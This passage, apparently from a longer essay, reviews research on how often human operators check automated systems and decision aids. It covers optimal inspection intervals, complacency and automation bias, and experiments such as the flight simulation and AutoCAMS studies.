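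In an invented example, each look takes 1 minute of the operator's time, the machine fails once every two hours on average (λ = 0.5), and each hour of undetected failure causes 100 minutes of extra work. Then *T*\* is √(2/50) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. If the machine fails a tenth as often, *T*\* rises to 0.63 hours, or 38 minutes. The table gives the time lost at these intervals and some alternatives.

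| Failures per hour | Minutes between looks | Cost of looking (minutes per hour) | Expected loss (minutes per hour) | Total (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

An ideal monitor thus looks less often at a more reliable machine, but not in proportion to the drop in failures. When failures become ten times rarer, the monitor should look only √10, or about 3.2, times less often. If an operator has been looking every 12 minutes, cutting back tenfold to once every two hours does no better than continuing to look every 12 minutes.

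The derivation is an illustration, but *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives a more general formula for how many times to inspect a machine per unit of time when its failure rate may change with age. If the failure rate is constant, the formula reduces to the square-root rule.

The rule is an approximation that works when a failure within any one interval is unlikely. In the example, the chance is about 10% for the first machine and 3% for the second. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, solved a similar problem without this restriction, for a machine that stops earning money when it fails. His machine earns $1,000 a day, has a 1% chance of failing each day, and costs $100 to inspect and $5,000 to mend. The best interval is 4.66 days, or 3.41 days if the machine fails twice as often. The square-root rule gives similar intervals of 4.5 and 3.2 days. Under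 both methods, inspections should become less than twice as frequent when the failure rate doubles.

Baker's figures also show that a poor schedule need not cost much. With the best interval, the machine makes $906 a day on average. Inspecting it only every ten days reduces this to $894, and inspecting it every day reduces it to $845. An operator who looks half as often as the ideal monitor may therefore lose very little, and in this case checking too often is the more expensive mistake.

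The square-root rule also assumes that every look reveals a failure if there is one. Kaio and Osaki considered inspections that sometimes miss failures. In one of their examples, where an inspection misses 10% of failures, the best policy is to wait 15.1 units of time before the first inspection and 13.4 before each later one. The later waits are shorter because an inspection that found nothing may have missed a failure. An operator who doubts their own ability to read a display has a similar reason to look more often, however much they trust the machine.

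### Working back from looks to trust

An operator who doesn't know the machine's true failure rate has to apply the rule using the rate they believe. Trust affects the rule through this belief, as it affects SEEV through expectancy. If the operator follows the rule, an observer can rearrange it to infer the believed rate: λ = 2*c*/(*LT*²). An operator who waits twice as long between looks as a colleague appears to expect a quarter as many failures.

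The calculation works only if *c* and *L* are the same for both people. Someone who expects as many failures as the more frequent checker would also be right to choose the longer wait if a look cost them four times as much, or an undetected failure a quarter as much. To estimate trust, an observer therefore has to measure these costs separately.

Some people may also have no particular failure rate in mind. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution for this case, a schedule that minimises the worst possible expected cost. A newcomer who follows such a schedule does so because they don't know the failure rate, so an observer who calculates λ from it would attribute to them an estimate they never made.

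People also depart from the optimal interval in consistent ways. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how long to wait between samples. They were penalized for each sample and for the squared error of their predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals, even when these were optimal. Sheridan and Rouse also calculated the signal for which each participant's choices would have been closest to optimal, and used its difference from the actual signal to measure how far that person was from the ideal.

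That is the same backward inference as calculating λ from *T*, and it reveals a person's belief only if they chose the best interval given that belief. Someone who dislikes waiting will look more often than their own estimate requires, and so will appear to trust the machine less than they do.

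## Complacency and warranted trust

In studies of monitoring, complacency means looking at a system less often than a stated standard requires. An observer who knows that an operator looks at a gauge every half hour cannot tell whether she is complacent without also knowing how often the standard requires her to look.

In everyday use, the word "complacency" does not specify how often someone should check. An early NASA definition, which automation researchers adopted, described it as a state of mind, a self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that a system is in order. Accident investigators use the word more loosely, and usually after something has gone wrong. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, recounts a near miss on a British railway in May 2015. A team of track workers walked back from their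 site after lunch without having the line closed to trains. They had done the same earlier without incident, and after the near miss they all agreed that complacency was a factor. If so, they had presumably been just as complacent on the earlier walk, but nobody had reason to say so at the time.

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents it examined, dating back to 2005. Aerossurance acknowledges that investigators may have used complacency as a convenient label. We can't tell from a figure like this how often equally relaxed workers came to no harm, or how much caution would have been enough.

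### The flight simulation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied the problem in the laboratory. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks within limits, and watched four engine gauges. An automatic system was supposed to correct any abnormal gauge reading. When it failed, the participant had to notice and correct the reading by hand.

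Parasuraman and colleagues varied how reliably the automatic system corrected malfunctions. It corrected 87.5% of them throughout for some participants, 56.25% throughout for others, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose system alternated. The researchers presented this as the first empirical evidence that complacency caused by automation harms performance.

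Some people in the constant-reliability group had a system that left almost half of all malfunctions uncorrected, so well-founded confidence in a good machine cannot be the whole explanation. Constant reliability may make people stop revising their opinion of a system, whether high or low, while reliability that changes every ten minutes gives them repeated reasons to look again.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had only the gauges to watch. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. If monitoring depended only on trust in the automatic system, removing the joystick and fuel-pump tasks should not have affected it, so those tasks must have contributed. This is a problem for premise 2, which assumes that nothing else affecting checking differs between the cases under comparison. Two operators who trust a system equally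 may monitor it very differently if only one of them has other tasks to do.

### What a missed failure can prove

The 1993 experiments measured whether participants detected failures, and Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the results. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in 2000, and Moray repeated the objection in 2003. They argued that complacency means looking too rarely, and that a missed failure does not establish this, because even someone who looks at the best possible rate will miss events that begin and end between two looks.

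In the flight simulation, an uncorrected malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds before the pointer reset itself. Someone who looks at the gauges every 20 seconds will catch half of these malfunctions on average, and someone who looks every 40 seconds will catch a quarter. Either interval could be right if the other tasks matter enough. A pilot in turbulence who let the aircraft drift so she could catch every malfunction would be making a mistake, despite her perfect detection rate.

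Chance also affects detection scores when failures are rare. Suppose a ten-minute period contains two failures, and a participant who looks every 20 seconds has an even chance of catching each one. The participant will catch both failures in about a quarter of such periods and neither in another quarter. An observer who had only the detection record might call the same person vigilant in one period and complacent in the next, even though the person looked equally often in both.

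Moray and Inagaki classified monitoring by comparing a person's sampling rate with the optimal one. A complacent monitor looks less often than is optimal, a eutactic monitor looks at the optimal rate, and a sceptical monitor looks more often, which takes time from other work. On a test that counts only detected failures, the sceptical monitor scores best. Parasuraman and colleagues' measure could not have revealed excessive monitoring, because it had no way of counting unnecessary looks.

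Moray and Inagaki objected to calling operators' behaviour complacent partly because they thought it unfair. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the real fault may be poor system design. If a display shows a failure for only ten seconds and the operator has three jobs, the operator will miss some failures because of the design.

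The same article says that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, suggested in 2012 that investigators drop the word "complacency" and instead ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. Both kinds of person will check less often than a supervisor would like, but only the one who underestimates the risk trusts the machine too much.

### An optimum for the same task

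Applying Moray and Inagaki's classes requires knowing the optimal rate. In 2004, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, engineers at the University of Toronto, repeated the flight simulation with an eye tracker and then calculated how often participants should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes the calculation.

The model divides the screen into three zones. The participant looks at the gauges *x* times a second, at the tracking display *y* times and at the fuel display *z* times. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each look takes one second and that people can watch only one zone at a time, so

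*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1.

The model gives each zone a penalty between 0, for perfect performance, and 1, for complete failure. The penalty for the gauges is the share of automation failures that the participant misses. For the other two zones, it is the share of time that the aircraft is outside the rectangle or the fuel is outside its limits. Participants had been told that the three tasks were equally important, so the model adds the three penalties together, and the best strategy has the lowest total.

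Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study to find out how performance in each zone improves as people look at it more often. Participants looked at one zone at a time, to the beat of a metronome. The researchers measured performance at three rates for each zone and fitted a curve to the results. The curves are flat at both ends because one extra look helps little when a person hardly ever looks, and not at all when they already look constantly.

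Reliability makes practically no difference to how often the ideal participant looks at each display. The total cost was lowest at *x* = 0.232, *y* = 0.651 and *z* = 0.117 for the system with 87.5% reliability, and at 0.228, 0.654 and 0.118 for the system with 56.25% reliability. In both cases the ideal participant looks at the gauges a little more often than every 4.5 seconds, at the tracking display every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

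The model calls for equally frequent checks of both systems, although most people would expect a better machine to need less watching. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the better system left 2 uncorrected and the worse one 7. The penalty in the model depends on the share of these failures that a participant misses, so missing both of the 2 counts as much as missing all 7. Failures also came at random, with nothing on the screen to suggest that one was due, so a participant had to look equally often in either condition to catch a given share of them.

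But the effort per failure was very different. At the optimal rate, a participant looks at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes, which is 20 looks per failure with the worse system and 70 with the better one. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that people with the better system "look for nothing" more often, and that the model includes this only indirectly, through what those people might be missing elsewhere on the screen.

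A plant manager would probably care about the number of missed failures, not the percentage, and by that measure the more reliable system warrants less checking. Under the square-root rule, which counts every failure and applies to failures that last until someone finds them, cutting failures from 7 to 2 would justify checking roughly half as often. A participant who did so would be close to eutactic if judged by the number of missed failures, but complacent if judged by the percentage. An optimal checking rate is therefore only as sound as its assumptions about losses, and a researcher who calls someone complacent needs to state those assumptions.

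### Were the participants complacent?

The repeated experiment had 24 participants, who each completed twelve ten-minute blocks. One group used the 87.5% system throughout and another used the 56.25% system. Two other groups had systems that alternated between these levels, one starting high and the other low. The group with constant high reliability detected a smaller share of failures than any other group. This differs somewhat from the 1993 result, in which detection was poorer under constant reliability in general.

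Eye tracking showed that the constant-high group also looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups. Its monitoring was significantly worse than the model's optimum, while that of the two alternating groups was not. Bagheri and Jamieson accept that one could read this as complacency, since the participants could have done better by looking more. The model's optimum also weakens Moray and Inagaki's objection in this task. Someone who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds gets at least two chances to see a ten-second failure and should miss very few, so a low detection rate suggests that something was wrong with the monitoring.

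Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless concluded that the data were inconsistent with complacency. Researchers had expected complacency to develop as people spent more time with a highly reliable system, but this group's monitoring worsened only over the first three blocks and then improved. By the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups and moving towards the optimum.

How much this proves depends on what complacency means. If it means monitoring below a standard, the group was complacent by the model's standard in the early blocks, even though it improved later. The deterioration over the first half hour also agrees with the 1993 finding that the effect appeared after about 20 minutes. But the later improvement is evidence against one explanation of the low rate, that people trust a reliable machine more as it keeps performing well and so watch it less.

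The evidence for the improvement is also limited. With 24 people in four groups, a few individuals could have shaped the trend, and the change in overall cost across all participants and blocks fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.09). Bagheri and Jamieson also list weaknesses in the benchmark. They assumed that people look at regular intervals, although a sensible operator would look at the fuel display more often as the level neared its limit. They fitted the curves to data from a handful of people. The model also assumes that participants never look away from the screen, but they had to look down at the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treat the optimum as a reference point and do not expect anyone to reach it.

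Most participants, including those with the worse system, missed the overall optimum. In every condition, people tended to look at the tracking display too little and the fuel display too much. Since both tasks were manual, this suggests that people are not very good at dividing their attention between three displays, rather than that they trusted the automation. The same difficulty may explain some of the neglect of the gauges.

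Bagheri and Jamieson mention another possible cause, from 1960s research on vigilance. Detecting a failure rewards a person for having looked, which encourages them to look again. The constant-high group had only two chances per block to earn this reward. They also received no message when they missed a failure, so a person who seldom looked would see very few failures, might conclude that the system was better than it was, and might never develop the low trust that more looking would have justified.

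### Complacency as a matter of attention

In the later blocks of the repeated experiment, the constant-high group monitored about as well as the others, judged by where they looked, but still detected significantly fewer failures. This difference remains unexplained. If they were looking often enough by then, they must have looked at some failures without noticing them.

The theory in Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) can accommodate this because it gives attention the central role. They reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, which agrees with the single-task result from 1993. An eye tracker records where participants look, but they can look at a gauge while still thinking about the fuel. If attention is what matters,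 counting looks may overstate how well someone is monitoring.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey also answer the objection that the concept of complacency merely blames operators. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Since trained professionals are also affected, complacency looks more like a predictable effect of the workload than personal negligence. Whether the repeated flight simulation contradicts the conclusion about practice depends on the measure, because participants' visual checking improved with practice but their detection of failures did not catch up.

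Parasuraman and Manzey's theory explains how people come to monitor less, but not how little monitoring is too little, so judging complacency still requires a standard. Under Carbonell's model of optimal monitoring, people should move attention from a reliable system to a demanding manual task, and doing so becomes complacent only when it goes too far.

In their model, complacency results from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Researchers have tried to measure the person's contribution with questionnaires. *Automation-induced complacency potential* tested ten new questions on 475 people online and found that the answers formed two separate scales, one of which was about using automation to relieve workload. A person may therefore be inclined towards complacency because they like having less to do, even if they don't think especially highly of the machine.

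### Missing advice and wrong advice

Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same processes. Automation bias means letting automated advice replace a proper search for other information. It can lead to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the aid did not prompt them, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation.

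In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tried to separate complacency from automation bias. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control system. A control group worked without help, while the others had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. The aid then failed, giving no advice to one group and wrong advice to another. Both failures were unexpected, whereas participants in earlier comparisons had different expectations of the two, which made the results hard to interpret.

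The aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload while it worked, but all of these benefits declined when it failed. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attributed to complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which they attributed to automation bias. They concluded that an aid should indicate when its advice is less certain, so that people know when to be careful.

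The difference makes sense because participants can see when a recommendation is missing and have to start diagnosing, whereas wrong advice looks just like right advice until they compare it with the state of the process. A person who had stopped checking could therefore recover from missing advice after a delay, but would probably follow wrong advice without realising that anything was wrong.

Complacency in this experiment is inferred from speed and accuracy, so Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here as well. Slow diagnosis after the aid stops giving output might mean that people had stopped following the process, but it could also mean that they were out of practice at diagnosing faults. The control group allows a useful comparison with people who never had the aid, but it does not establish how much checking the aid warranted.

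The participants' trust also had some justification, because they had seen only correct advice and had no reason to expect the next recommendation to be different. Trust is warranted when the system's actual reliability in the task justifies it, and a short run of successes is imperfect evidence of that reliability. An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 59% chance of being right five times in a row. A person who trusts such an aid completely after five correct trials is understandably overestimating its reliability.

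### The same rate with two machines

Slides by Christopher Wickens, published by the National Academies, plot people's trust in automation against its reliability. More trust than the reliability justifies leads to complacency and automation bias, and less leads people to ignore the system or turn it off. An observer who has only a record of behaviour can make a similar plot by replacing trust with how often people check the system.

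The table uses the two machines from the earlier example in which looking takes time. The best interval between looks is 12 minutes for the unreliable machine and 38 minutes for the reliable one. Each cell gives Moray and Inagaki's class for that combination and the expected minutes lost per hour of operation.

| | Reliable machine (one failure in 20 hours) | Unreliable machine (one failure in 2 hours) |
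|---|---|---|
| Low checking (every 38 minutes) | Eutactic: 3.2 | Complacent: 17.4 |
| High checking (every 12 minutes) | Sceptical: 5.5 | Eutactic: 10.0 |

Looking every 38 minutes is optimal for an operator of the reliable machine, but an operator who does the same with the unreliable one loses 7.4 minutes an hour more than necessary. An eye tracker would produce identical records in the two cases, so an observer could tell them apart only by finding out how often each machine fails.

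Even then, the observer would know whether the operator looks often enough, but not whether her trust is warranted. With the reliable machine, her monitoring would be eutactic whether she had learned the system's errors, like Ferrario and Loi's trained physician, or had not, like their enthusiast. With the unreliable machine, she may look too rarely because she trusts it too much or because she has no time to look more often.

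The operator's classification can also change while her behaviour stays the same. Suppose a seal wears out and the reliable machine begins to fail once every two hours. If she still checks it every 38 minutes, she is now complacent by the standard, even though she has no evidence yet that anything has changed. Because she checks so rarely, she may take a while to find out.

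## Cross-checking a decision aid: what people open and what they take in

When a decision aid names a fault, an operator who cross-checks it has to decide which readings to consult before she orders the repair, not how often to sample them. To judge whether she consulted enough readings, a researcher needs to know which ones she saw and which could have exposed a wrong diagnosis. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology developed a method that identifies both. Their results also bear on a puzzling finding from the repeated flight simulation, in which people with reliable automation eventually looked at the gauges about as often as everyone else but still missed more failures.

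### A spacecraft with hidden readings

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used AutoCAMS 2.0, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. Five automatic subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Faults such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems. When one does, an alarm light comes on, and the participant has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the choice was wrong, the light stays red and the participant has to continue controlling the subsystem by hand until they have ordered the right repair and the system has completed it.

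A decision aid displays a diagnosis together with the alarm. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. Each of these is hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then it stays visible for ten seconds. The computer logs each click, so the researchers know which readings a participant opened between the alarm and the repair order. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking the diagnosis takes time away from these tasks.

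People could monitor the Delft dials with their peripheral vision, without any recorded glance. AutoCAMS avoids this problem by hiding each reading until the participant clicks on it, so every check is logged. This makes the task somewhat artificial. An operator in a control room can often compare two gauges at a glance, whereas an AutoCAMS participant must click on both and may have to remember the first value while finding the second. The researchers also counted only readings opened after the alarm, so a participant who had looked at the oxygen tank five seconds earlier and remembered the level would appear not to have checked it.

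### Three measures and a standard

Manzey and colleagues derived three measures of cross-checking from the log. The first, verification time, runs from the alarm to the first repair order, correct or not. The second is the share of relevant readings that the participant opened, where a relevant reading is any that could help test the diagnosis. The third is the share of necessary readings that the participant opened, where a necessary reading is one that must be seen to confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt.

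Suppose five readings are relevant to a diagnosis, and two of them are necessary and sufficient to verify it. A participant who opens all five scores 100% for both relevant and necessary readings. One who opens only the two necessary readings scores 40% for relevant readings and 100% for necessary ones. A third who opens only the other three scores 60% and 0%, so she has opened more readings than the second participant but has not verified the diagnosis.

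The researchers used a task analysis to work out which readings a person would need to confirm each fault. The simplest faults required two readings, and those of medium difficulty required three or four. For the hardest, two readings still left two possible faults, and the participant had to intervene in the system twice to tell them apart. The measure included these interventions as necessary steps, along with the readings.

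Manzey and colleagues call the result a model of "eutactic" sampling, borrowing Moray and Inagaki's term. But it is a different kind of standard from an optimal monitoring rate, because the task analysis establishes only what would prove a diagnosis right or wrong. It does not balance the time and effort of looking against the harm of an undetected failure, as the square-root rule does. A participant who skips a necessary reading has not verified the diagnosis, but whether she should have verified it depends on how much time and effort the check takes and how often the aid is wrong.

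The aid in their first experiment correctly diagnosed 18 of 19 faults. Someone who accepted every diagnosis without opening a single reading would have ordered the wrong repair about 5% of the time, whereas participants working without an aid during the same period got their first repair order wrong about 9% of the time. Careful use of the aid could have reduced errors further. The researchers had warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses, so an incomplete check fell short of their instructions. Premise 5 requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Without those instructions, setting that standard would require weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of errors, as well as a task analysis.

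The same kind of log can also record monitoring. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey counted how many readings people opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault, while the aid was silent. To measure checking of the aid's diagnosis after an alarm, they used the share of relevant readings that people opened, from 0 (no verification) to 1 (complete verification). They treated lower scores on either measure as a sign of greater complacency but found no link between the two, so neither could have replaced the other. With only 23 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a weak link.

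### Fifty-six students and one wrong diagnosis

For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation. The students spent a 4.5-hour session learning to identify and manage the faults, and all passed a test at the end. On another day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Fourteen students had no aid in any block. The other 42 had one of three versions of the aid in the second, third and fourth blocks. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated version carried out those actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in these blocks, but it misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

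During the 18 regular faults, students opened on average 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not change significantly from block to block. The share of relevant readings they opened fell, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as better technique. In their view, the students had learned which readings they needed to verify a diagnosis and stopped opening the others. An observer who counted relevant readings would have recorded a steady decline in checking and might have inferred growing trust, although the students were verifying the diagnoses about as completely as before.

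The three measures also disagreed about the effect of the different versions of the aid.

| Measure | Change over the three aided blocks | Difference between versions of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | None detected | Shorter with the most automated version than with the one that only diagnosed |
| Share of relevant readings | Fell | None detected |
| Share of necessary readings | None detected | None detected overall, but lower with the most automated version for the hardest faults |

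Students with the most automated version of the aid ordered the correct repair an average of 20.9 seconds after the alarm, compared with 28.3 seconds for those whose aid only diagnosed the fault. For faults of low and medium difficulty, they opened as many of the necessary readings as the other groups, so a shorter time did not always mean that they had checked less.

Across all versions, students checked the aid's diagnoses less completely as the faults became harder to verify. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium difficulty and 91.1% for the hardest. The most automated version stood out on the hardest faults because most students who used it opened the readings but tended to omit the interventions that would have distinguished the two possible faults. Manzey and colleagues point out that these students never had to control the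 system by hand after confirming a diagnosis, and suggest that they carried the habit of not intervening over into their checks. The extra effort may also have discouraged them, whatever they thought of the aid.

When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. These errors were split six, seven and five across the three versions, a difference well within chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose.

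Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to discover the error but still ordered the wrong repair. As a group, the 18 had not opened a significantly smaller share of the necessary readings than the students who rejected the diagnosis.

The pattern was different in the 2008 experiment, where 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis but only about a fifth of them had opened all the readings needed to check it. In that experiment, the amount of checking was a good indication of who was at risk of missing the error. During the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, people who later caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, while those who later missed it had opened 49%.

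The two experiments may be compatible. Participants in 2008 opened 60% of the relevant readings on average and differed greatly from one another, so counting the readings separated thorough checkers from careless ones. In the later experiment nearly everyone opened nearly all the necessary readings, so the counts differed little between people. The figures of 60% and 93.5% are not directly comparable, since many relevant readings are not necessary, but the contrast suggests that counting is most informative when people skip many checks. Once most people open the readings they need, whether they catch an error depends more on how they use the information.

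### Time spent on each reading

Manzey and colleagues next compared how long students spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was right, the students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis did not differ from those who would reject it. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, the students who rejected it spent much longer on each reading than before. Those who followed it spent about as long as usual, as if the readings had matched the diagnosis again.

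The researchers call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. They suggest that these students kept up the cross-checking routine they had learned in training but no longer paid attention to the readings. This would also explain the missed failures in the repeated flight simulation.

The extra time could, however, be a result of noticing the error, since a student who sees that a flow is too low has a reason to keep studying it. The times therefore show that the students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not react to the contradiction, but not that they had been less attentive beforehand. Less attentive students might also have spent less time per reading in the earlier blocks, and these students did not. Either their attention lapsed only at the critical fault, or students can spend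 the same time on a reading whether or not they are paying attention.

The log recorded clicks, not eye movements, so some of the 11 students may have opened a reading and then turned to the carbon dioxide entry without looking at it. A 2007 flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which Manzey and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that people can look at an instrument and still miss what it shows. Pilots looked at the display that showed the current mode of their flight management system but still made errors about the mode. For anyone who uses clicks to count checks, it makes little difference whether a person failed to look or failed to notice, since both leave the same entry in the log.

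### Could the students have misunderstood or overruled the readings?

Students might also have followed the wrong diagnosis because they did not understand the readings. Manzey and colleagues think this unlikely, since the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Results from the group without an aid support this view. One of its 14 members misdiagnosed the fault, compared with 18 of the 42 students with an aid. At the unaided group's rate, about three of the 42 would have done so. A rate based on 14 people is imprecise, but a lack of understanding would have to be far more common among the aided students to explain the difference, which is unlikely because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

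Another possibility is that students noticed the contradiction but gave it too little weight. This would be automation bias in the narrow sense of a biased decision, though it could be a reasonable one. After 18 correct diagnoses, a student might suspect that she had misread a gauge. Manzey and colleagues argue against this explanation because students who noticed a conflict would have needed time to resolve it, and these students took no extra time. But a student could dismiss an odd reading instantly. The researchers acknowledged that their data were "not fully conclusive" and ran a second experiment partly for this reason.

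They also reject confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, arguing that the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. This argument is less convincing. A clear reading is hard to misinterpret once a person has taken it in, but expectations can also influence what a person takes in. Someone who has just read that a valve is blocked knows roughly what the flow meter should show, and a brief glance may not be enough to correct that expectation.

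### Asking people what they had seen

The second experiment tested what participants knew about the readings they had opened. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had first presented it at a conference in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*. The participants were 88 engineering students who used the most automated version of the aid. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. They asked about these relations because comparing readings is the only way to tell similar faults apart.

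The researchers compared the answers with the log to distinguish three reasons a student might have chosen the wrong repair. The student might have skipped a necessary reading, opened everything but been unable to report what it showed, or known about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. The proportion was lower than in the first experiment, partly because half of the students had already seen the aid fail once. Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth did not know how two critical readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth could report all the contradictory information but could not clearly explain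 why he had followed the aid.

Conscious dismissal of the evidence therefore accounts for at most one of the 11 errors. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. The criteria differ slightly, since the researchers describe the first group's mistakes in terms of values and relations and the second group's in terms of which readings they recalled. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the large difference between four out of five and four out of 77, despite the small number of people who made the error.

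Poor recall could still have arisen after the decision. The questions came immediately, so ordinary forgetting is unlikely, but a student who had just accepted a diagnosis might have inferred the nitrogen flow from it and reported that. Students who rejected the diagnosis also had a better reason to remember the readings, because they had changed their minds based on them. Some of the difference in memory may therefore be a result of detecting the error rather than a cause of it.

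The wrong answers also make confirmation bias harder to dismiss. Three students said the nitrogen flow was standard, which is what the wrong diagnosis implied. If students had merely been inattentive, some might have said they did not know the value or given a variety of wrong ones. But a normal level is also the obvious guess for anyone who has not been paying attention. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and they may both be true, since the less attention a person pays to a reading, the more easily an expectation can take its place.

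### Frequency and depth

The argument that fewer checks mean more trust assumes, in premise 3, that every act in the record is a real check. The AutoCAMS experiments make this doubtful even under favourable conditions, where participants were trained and explicitly told to check, and the log captured every reading they opened. A person can still open the right information at the right time without testing the diagnosis against it.

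Checking varies in frequency and depth. Frequency is how often a person checks, or how many of the available readings they open. Depth is how far they take in the readings and compare them with the aid's output. A click log measures frequency very accurately but gives almost no information about depth. Reichenbach and colleagues measured complacency by the share of necessary readings a person opened. By that measure, the five students who had opened everything before they made the error were not complacent at the critical fault. Manzey and colleagues accordingly broadened their account of automation bias to include inattentive processing as well as incomplete checks.

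Operator A at the chemical plant opened the gauges before all five repairs, so her verification rate was 1 and her trust score, which is 1 minus that rate, was 0. If she took in what the gauges showed on only two of those occasions, her rate of real checks was 0.4 and her true trust score was 0.6. A colleague who opened the gauges before only two of the five repairs, but read them carefully both times, would also have a true score of 0.6. An observer using the plant's log would score him 0.6 and her 0, and would conclude that he trusted the aid far more than she did.

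Counting a check when someone opens information but doesn't take it in makes people appear to check more, and therefore trust less, than they do. Missing a real check has the opposite effect, but the two errors need not cancel out. Recording every click captures many of the missed checks but still counts the empty ones, so a more detailed log does not necessarily make the total more accurate.

Depth of checking is hard to measure in ordinary work. The time spent per reading distinguished the two groups of students only when the aid was wrong, so a supervisor could not use it to identify inattentive operators when the aid is working correctly. A recall test gives more direct evidence, but it interrupts the task, and people who expect another one may start memorising readings they would otherwise have glanced at. Planting a wrong diagnosis tests whether someone's checks catch an error, but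 it yields only one pass or fail per person, and experiencing a failure can change how that person checks afterwards.

It is also unclear how these results would carry over to experienced operators. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which develop over months or years at work had only a few hours to develop in their laboratory. With repetition, operators might keep opening the same two gauges but take in less of what they show. Or they might learn to recognise an abnormal value in a fraction of a second, so a very short look could be a thorough check.

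How closely people read the readings might reflect their trust better than how often they open them. The instruction to check could keep students opening the readings whatever they thought of the aid, but it could not guarantee that they paid attention, and someone who is confident that a diagnosis is right has less reason to study the evidence. But tiredness and the competing tasks could make students' reading just as shallow. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing each person's trust in the aid with how closely they read, and Manzey and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

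## How closely checking follows stated trust

Other researchers have compared how people rate their trust in a system with how they monitor it. If people who report more trust consistently check less, researchers could count checks instead of interrupting people's work with a questionnaire. The number of checks would predict each person's trust score exactly if the correlation between the two were −1, less accurately as the correlation got closer to 0, and not at all at 0.

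### The pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated milk pasteurising plant and rated their trust in its automation. Trust correlated highly with use, as operators used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control where they did not trust it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

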